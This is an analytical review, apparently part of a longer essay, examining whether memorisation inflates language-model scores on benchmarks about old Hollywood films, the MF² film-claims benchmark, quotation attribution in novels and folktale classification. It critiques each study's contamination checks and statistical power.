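| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.6 | 48.1 | 39.3 | 58.9 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.2 | 39.2 | 34.2 | 48.1 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.1 | 36.9 | – | 45.9 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.5 | 32.2 | 29.1 | 32.8 | – |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 20.4 | 27.7 | 24.2 | – | – |

The first column doesn't fully support the researchers' conclusion that models can't answer these questions from what they already know. None of these models took part in the filtering, which makes the result more convincing than the 25% average, but they are smaller than the three that did and probably know less about old films. The researchers also describe this run as "question only", which may mean that the prompt left out the title and year. If so, a model often couldn't have told which Charles or Michael a question was about.

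Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.1V scored slightly further below 25% than bad luck would probably explain. The filter may be responsible here too, because it removed questions that three models had answered correctly, including any where the most plausible option was right. The most plausible option is therefore more likely to be wrong in the remaining questions, and a model that relies on plausibility will do worse than chance.

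The other columns show that the models used the films. Gemini 3 Flash gained 21.5 points from the subtitles and 34.5 from the full video. Four other models designed for long videos, which received 64 frames and no sound, scored between 23.4% and 27.2%, so the frames alone helped little.

Still, some of the gain from watching a film could come from memorized information that the footage triggered and the title alone didn't. Passages from a novel might have the same effect. The filter can't remove questions that depend on such information, because the models failed them when given only the title. It is hard to say how common this is. Supplying scenes from elsewhere in the film would be a partial check, since they might prompt recall of the film without showing the answer, but scenes from the same story often contain relevant clues.

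The removed questions would have raised Gemini 3 Flash's final score by at most roughly 7.5 points. If it had answered all 151 correctly with the film, it would have scored 68.6% on the full set instead of 61.1%. That difference is all inflation only if the removed questions were otherwise as hard as the rest. They may well have been easier, in which case a model with no knowledge of the films would also have scored higher on the full set.

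This also affects the comparison with people. The human participants answered an average of 13.3 questions per film, more than the filtered benchmark's average, so their 82.0% almost certainly comes from the unfiltered set. If the filter removed many easy questions, people might score lower on the filtered set, and the gap between Gemini and people would then be smaller than the current figure of about 21 points.

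### Better-known films were not easier

If memory were still helping after the filter, models might do better on better-known films. Bamman and colleagues looked for this in two ways. They counted Google results for each film's title, and they tested whether each model could name the film from five still frames, using ten sets of frames per film. They then compared both measures with the model's accuracy on each film in its best set-up, which was the full video for Gemini and clip captions for the other two:

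| Model | Correlation with Google results | Correlation with naming the film |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.27 | −0.26 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.25 | −0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.45 | −0.16 |

All six correlations are negative, so models did slightly worse, if anything, on films that were prominent online or easy for them to recognise. This is decent evidence against a large remaining advantage for famous films.

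The correlation check doesn't rule out a smaller effect of familiarity. The researchers ran it after filtering, which had already removed many of the questions on which fame would have helped. If models knew the answers to five of the 13 questions about a famous film and one of the 13 about an obscure film, the filter would have removed more of the famous film's questions. If those were also the easier questions, the famous film would be left with a harder set, and the correlation could turn negative even though familiarity still helped with some of the remaining questions. Running the same check on all 779 questions would have shown whether fame mattered before the filter.

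Both measures of familiarity are also crude. A Google search for film titles such as *Rain*, *Sally*, *Tulsa* and *Happy Days* will mostly count pages about something else, unless the researchers added other words to the query. In the recognition test, Gemini named the film in 28.4% of attempts, but GPT-5-mini did so in only 3.3% and Claude Haiku in 2.1%. Claude therefore succeeded about 13 times in 610 attempts, which is too few to rank 61 films by how well it knows them. A model can also know a film's plot without recognising its actors or sets. Each film has only about ten questions left, so a single answer changes the accuracy for that film by roughly ten percentage points.

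### One model's memory in another model's captions

A closed-book test of one model can miss knowledge that comes from another. When GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku answered questions from clip captions, they relied on Gemini 3 Flash's descriptions of the clips. If Gemini recognised *His Girl Friday*, it might write "Hildy" where the clip shows only a woman in a hat, or explain a motive that becomes clear an hour later. The other model would then benefit from Gemini's familiarity with the film, even if it had none itself.

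Bamman and colleagues conclude that Gemini's knowledge of the films influenced its captions enough to affect the other models' answers. They compared Gemini's question-only accuracy on each film with the accuracy of all three models in their best set-up. The correlation was 0.43 for Gemini, 0.37 for Claude Haiku and 0.22 for GPT-5-mini.

This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. The correlation for GPT-5-mini is not statistically significant. Gemini's question-only average was also close to chance, so the differences between films probably reflect luck and easily guessed options as well as knowledge. A film with many easily guessed questions would raise both Gemini's and Claude's scores, even if the captions contained nothing from memory. Their question-only scores, which involved no captions, do correlate across films at 0.28.

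The researchers could separate these explanations by having a model that knows little about old films write the captions. If Claude's results then no longer correlated with Gemini's question-only scores, the original captions would be the likely cause. They could also check the captions for names or facts that don't appear in the clips, which would be more direct evidence than any correlation.

### *Movie Facts and Fibs*

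An earlier benchmark produced a similar result with less famous films. For *Movie Facts and Fibs (MF²)*, Zaranis, Farinhas and colleagues (2025) chose 53 films released between 1920 and 1970, favouring those with few user reviews on IMDb to reduce contamination. Some of the films are still well known, and eleven, including *A Star Is Born* and *Meet John Doe*, also appear in the collection of Hollywood hits.

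The benchmark has 868 pairs of claims, one true and one false, that differ as little as possible. Karpinska and colleagues' test on recent novels uses the same format. The claims concern memorable events, motives, emotions and causes. In one pair, an official brings a woman's sister to a hotel, in one claim to make the woman testify and in the other to make her feel safe. Guessing gives 50% on single claims and 25% on pairs.

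Zaranis and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with different kinds of information about the films:

| Information supplied | Single claims correct | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Title and year | 66.3% | 43.7% |
| Wikipedia synopsis | 61.8% | 25.5% |
| Still frames | 64.2% | 37.2% |
| Subtitles | 76.2% | 56.7% |
| Still frames and subtitles | 77.6% | 60.6% |

(The paper's main results give 76.2% instead of 77.6% for single claims with frames and subtitles, but the figure for pairs is the same.)

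People who had watched the films scored 90.5% on single claims and 84.1% on pairs. They answered from memory, without notes or rewatching the film.

After correction for guessing, the 66.3% score on single claims becomes a known share of 33%. That is well above the Hollywood benchmark's share of about a fifth, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro is an older model and many of the films are more obscure. The type of question may explain the difference. Reviews and plot summaries usually cover the memorable events in these claims, but rarely mention who smokes or where the camera is. Some of the false claims may also be implausible. One pair about *Scandal Sheet* concerns whether a newspaper's sales rose or fell after readers learned that its editor was a murderer, and most people would guess correctly. Zaranis and colleagues don't report a test of the claims without the titles, so their results can't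 separate familiarity from plausibility either.

Gemini did better from the title than from still frames, but this may reflect poor visual perception more than memory of the films. It received 120 frames per film, or about one every 44 seconds, and no dialogue. *MovieRecapsQA* (2026), another benchmark of questions about films, reports that removing the pictures often made models' answers more factually accurate, and that models had more trouble perceiving what is on screen than reasoning about it.

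### When a model sets its memory aside

Gemini scored 18 points lower on pairs with the Wikipedia synopsis than with only the title and year. This is strange because Gemini could still use everything it knew about the film, so the synopsis should have helped or, at worst, made no difference. Zaranis and colleagues infer that Gemini's existing knowledge was more useful than the synopsis, but this doesn't explain why it stopped using that knowledge.

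This may be because Gemini rejected both claims in a pair whenever the synopsis didn't mention the event. A model that gives both claims the same answer gets exactly one right, and the share of such pairs is twice the difference between the scores in the two columns. Gemini gave both claims the same answer in about 45% of pairs when it had only the title, and in about 73% when it had the synopsis.

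It certainly did this in some cases with subtitles. In the thriller *Suddenly*, gunmen take over a family's house, and the grandfather deliberately spills water on the floor as part of a plan to electrocute one of them. The false claim says he spilled it by accident. Given only subtitles, Gemini rejected both the true claim and the false one because the dialogue doesn't establish who spilled the water. It accepted both when given still frames, with or without subtitles. When it had frames and subtitles together, it justified accepting the true claim by arguing that the spill looked accidental.

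If Gemini used everything it knew when it also had the frames and subtitles, the earlier formula implies that familiarity inflated its score on single claims by about 11 points. But if it answered strictly from the material it was given, it may have left some of its knowledge unused, and the inflation would then be smaller. The closed-book score alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

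## Naming the speaker in novels, where memory did not explain the score

In quotation attribution, a model is given the text of a novel and must decide which character speaks each line of dialogue. Most tests use famous classics, so familiarity could easily inflate the scores. Researchers tested Llama 3 for this effect and concluded that memory did not explain its high accuracy. They are probably right about most of the score, but their evidence does not rule out a smaller effect.

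### An exchange between the Bennets

A reader who has never heard of the Bennets can identify the speaker of all three quotations in a scene from *Pride and Prejudice*. Mrs Bennet tells her husband that he must call on Mr Bingley, and the narrator adds "said Mrs. Bennet", which makes the quotation explicit. The reply begins "No, no. You forced me into visiting him last year". This quotation is implicit because the narrator doesn't say who is speaking, but the narration that follows mentions "his wife", which tells the reader that the husband spoke. He then says that he despises such etiquette, and the narrator adds only "said he". This quotation is anaphoric, which means the reader has to work out whom a pronoun or common noun refers to.

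*The Project Dialogism Novel Corpus* (Vishnubhotla, Hammond and Hirst, 2022) annotates the speakers of 35,978 quotations in 22 novels. The corpus gained six more novels in June 2023.

### Llama 3 against earlier systems

*Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, presented in 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, describes a test of Llama 3 8B on all 28 novels. The researchers numbered the quotations in each stretch of text, listed the characters with their other names, and asked the model to name every speaker. They counted only characters with at least ten quotations. They also annotated a novel published after the model's training data ended. For comparison, they used BookNLP+, a program trained on annotated quotations, and an earlier result for ChatGPT, which had handled one quotation at a time:

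| System | First 22 novels | Six added novels | One new novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 71% | – | – |
| BookNLP+ | 78.5% | 79.2% | 98.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.6% | 88.5% | 97.9% |

Llama's lead on the classics came entirely from implicit and anaphoric quotations. On the first 22 novels, it attributed 89.1% of these quotations correctly, compared with 68.9% for BookNLP+. On explicit quotations, it scored about four points lower than BookNLP+.

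ChatGPT's low score suggests that memory isn't enough to identify who is speaking. In name cloze, ChatGPT filled 82% of the blanks in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, whereas Llama 3 8B filled 47%. But ChatGPT scored almost 20 points lower than Llama 3 8B on attribution, probably in large part because it had to treat each quotation separately.

### Looking for memory of the books

The researchers first tried name cloze, but Llama 3 8B averaged only 4% and scored zero on about half of the novels, including *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, on which GPT-4 had scored 42%. They suspected that name cloze was failing to detect some of what the model had memorized, so they devised another test, called corrupted speaker guessing.

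In this probe, the model receives a book's title and author, a quotation, and the ten sentences on either side of it. The researchers replace the speaker's name throughout the passage with another of the same gender. In a passage from Jane Austen's *Persuasion*, for example, Captain Wentworth becomes Captain Stone. The researchers count the answer "Wentworth" as memory, because that name appears nowhere in the passage, and "Stone" as reasoning.

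On average across the 28 novels, Llama gave the original name about 10% of the time and the replacement about 61%. It gave the original name most often for *The Age of Innocence*, at 27%, and never for the new novel.

The researchers then checked whether Llama attributed quotations more accurately in the novels it had memorised best. The correlation between accuracy and memorisation was 0.15 using name cloze and 0.09 using the new probe. Both correlations were 0.01 for implicit and anaphoric quotations, the types on which Llama led. They were higher for explicit quotations, at 0.27 and 0.34, but Llama did not lead on those. Accuracy correlated much more strongly, at 0.52, with how often the model followed the altered passage.

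The researchers base their conclusion mainly on these low correlations, but with only 28 novels, the estimates are imprecise. A measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.45.

Corrupted speaker guessing can detect some gist memory as well as memory for wording, since a model that has memorised only the cast of *Persuasion* may infer that the captain must be Wentworth. But it detects this memory only when the model answers from it instead of from the passage. A model that has memorised a great deal about Wentworth but answers "Stone", the name in the passage, is counted as reasoning. The same memory could still help it with a difficult quotation in the ordinary test, where memory and text agree. The researchers acknowledge that they can't be sure the model is reasoning as a person would, and that larger models might rely more on memory.

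### Looking for memory of the annotations

A model could also have learned the answers from the published annotations (direct inclusion). The six novels added in June 2023 help check this, because Llama 3 8B's training data ended in March 2023. The novels include classics such as *Oliver Twist*, so only their annotations were new to the model.

Llama scored 2.1 points lower on these six novels than on the first 22. Scores vary so much between novels that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 6 points lower to 2 points higher. Even a 6-point drop would be half of Llama's 12-point lead over BookNLP+ on the original novels.

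The researchers also used Min-K%, a test based on the words in a text to which a model assigns the lowest probabilities. Those probabilities should be higher if the model was trained on the text. They paired each of the six added novels with an older one that Llama had memorised to a similar degree, and found no significant difference between the two sets of annotations.

This second check adds little evidence. It rests on six pairs, and Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that tests of this general kind barely beat random guessing in most settings.

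### One new novel

The new novel was *Dark Corners* by Katie Rush. Llama 3 8B named the right speaker for 97.9% of its quotations, and the larger Llama 3 70B made three mistakes in 1,442. Evidently, both models can attribute dialogue in a book they were not trained on.

However, the researchers set out to explain Llama's lead over earlier systems, and Llama had no lead on *Dark Corners*. BookNLP+ scored 98.5%, about 20 points more than on the classics, so the novel must be unusually easy, and it left Llama almost no room to do better. Llama's lead on the classics could therefore still come either from reading difficult dialogue better than BookNLP+ or from familiarity with the books. The large number of quotations doesn't solve this problem, because they all come from one novel. Several new novels on which BookNLP+ scored around 78% would be a much better test.

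A later system provided stronger evidence. Michel, Attali and Epure (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, trained a much smaller model to find the words in the surrounding text that refer to the speaker. It scored 94.5% on the original 22 novels, always tested on books left out of its training for the task, while Llama 3 8B scored 89.8%. The small model processed 2,000 tokens at a time, but a version limited to 500, about a page, still scored 92.7%.

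A system that chooses among references in the passage can't answer from a remembered cast list alone. It may have learned something about these classics in pretraining, but its results make it very likely that nearby text is enough to score higher than Llama did, though they don't show that Llama used only the text.

### Memorised passages and correct labels

A comparison between whole novels can miss an effect that occurs in only a few passages. In *On Classification with Large Language Models in Cultural Analytics*, Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2024) looked for memory one passage at a time. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B on ten tasks, such as telling haiku from other poems and naming the emotion a character feels.

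GPT-4o did suspiciously well at sorting folktales into 70 standard types, getting 83.8% right, against 61.6% for the best model trained on the task. In type 982, for example, an old father pretends to have money so that his children will treat him well. When the researchers searched the web for the text of a tale of this type, the results included the type number.

For each passage, Bamman and colleagues selected the five least predictable words and asked the model to fill in each one from a context of 25 tokens. They counted the passage as memorised if the model got at least four right. They then checked whether the model was more likely to label memorised passages correctly. These are some of the results for GPT-4o:

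| Task | Passages memorised | Correlation with a correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Telling real, imagined and retold stories apart | 13.7% | −0.021 |
| Identifying a folktale's type | 11.6% | 0.027 |
| Telling narrative from other writing | 7.6% | 0.042 |
| Naming a character's emotion | 2.2% | −0.063 |

The researchers planned for 29 such tests across the three models. About one or two would be expected to pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance, so they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and here lowers it to about 0.17%. Four results, one of them negative, passed the 5% threshold, but none passed the corrected one. GPT-4o's 0.042 for narrative writing came closest.

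Even if that correlation is real, memorisation would have raised GPT-4o's total accuracy by only half a point. The correlation implies that the model was about 6 points more accurate on memorised passages, but there were very few of them.

The folktale result is less precise. GPT-4o had memorised about 38 of the 328 tales, and its accuracy on them could plausibly have been from 9 points lower to 15 points higher than on the rest. Even a 15-point advantage would add less than 2 points to its total, far too little to explain a 22-point lead.

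This calculation covers only memory of wording. A model can recognise the story of the pretended fortune in a version it has never seen and recall its type number from an encyclopedia. The passage would count as not memorised, even though the model answered from familiarity. Bamman and colleagues note that they tested memory of the text alone, not of its link to a label, and that memory of that link may be impossible to separate from understanding the task. There is even less evidence for the one task about characters, because GPT-4o had memorised only about six of the 276 passages.

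### When no effect means little

A statistical test can find nothing because there is nothing to find or because it is too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, worked out what this means for tests of whether a model has seen a benchmark. The strength of such a test depends on three things: the share of items the model has seen, how differently it behaves on them, and the number of items tested. Their formula for a basic test is roughly

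number of items needed = (2.5 / (share seen × difference))².

Here the difference is in standard deviations, and the formula gives the number of items needed for an 80% chance of detection. If a model has seen 10% of the items and scores half a standard deviation higher on them, the test needs about 2,500 items. If it has seen only 5%, the test needs about 10,000. Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable when the number it gave was small, so it is only a rough guide.

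Existing detection methods often fail in practice too. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three of them on 25 models, and the methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases.

Other null results about familiarity need the same caution. For example, *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) reports that an author's popularity did not predict how well a version of Llama 3 8B trained for the task identified the author of an excerpt. Yet the base model had already named the right author for 43% of the excerpts that the trained version got right. The base model may have recognised the style or remembered the books, and popularity is too crude a measure to distinguish the two.

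### Answers that memory rarely holds

Besides these null results, the task itself leaves little room for memory to help with quotation attribution, because the answer is usually close to the quotation. Michel and colleagues found that only 2% of quotations lacked a usable reference to the speaker within their 2,000-token passages.

The speaker also changes from line to line. The original corpus averages about 1,600 quotations per novel, and knowing that Elizabeth is the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* doesn't tell a model which Bennet is speaking in a given line. A character's age, by contrast, stays much the same throughout many novels, so a model can learn it once and reuse it. *S-VoCAL* (2026), a dataset for inferring such attributes from out-of-copyright books, warns that good scores on it may not carry over to recent books.

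Finally, people write about Mr Darcy's proposal but rarely about who says an ordinary line, such as the reply to Mrs Bennet's remark on visiting. They also rarely discuss how much time passes in a scene, and familiarity had no clear effect on GPT-4's estimates of it. However, this lack of discussion no longer protects the speaker test if the annotations enter the training data, because they list the speaker of every line.

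Guessing a sitcom character from dialogue also involves identifying the speaker, but a script with its speaker labels removed has no narrator to add "said he", so a model given only the scene has to know something about the characters already. In a scene from *The Big Bang Theory* that Sang and colleagues describe, one of two people on a stairwell says that he and "the guys" are thinking of investing in Stuart's comic book store. The candidates are Leonard and Penny, and the annotators identified Leonard because an earlier scene shows him discussing the investment with his friends. Needing to know the characters already may partly explain why renaming them lowered scores so much on that task.

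The features that keep memory from inflating quotation-attribution scores also limit what the task measures. A model can identify Mr Bennet as the speaker from the order of the turns and the words "his wife", without understanding that he is teasing her. Questions about what a minor character wants in a particular exchange could test more of character understanding while still limiting the help from memory to some extent, provided the passage contains enough evidence to answer them.
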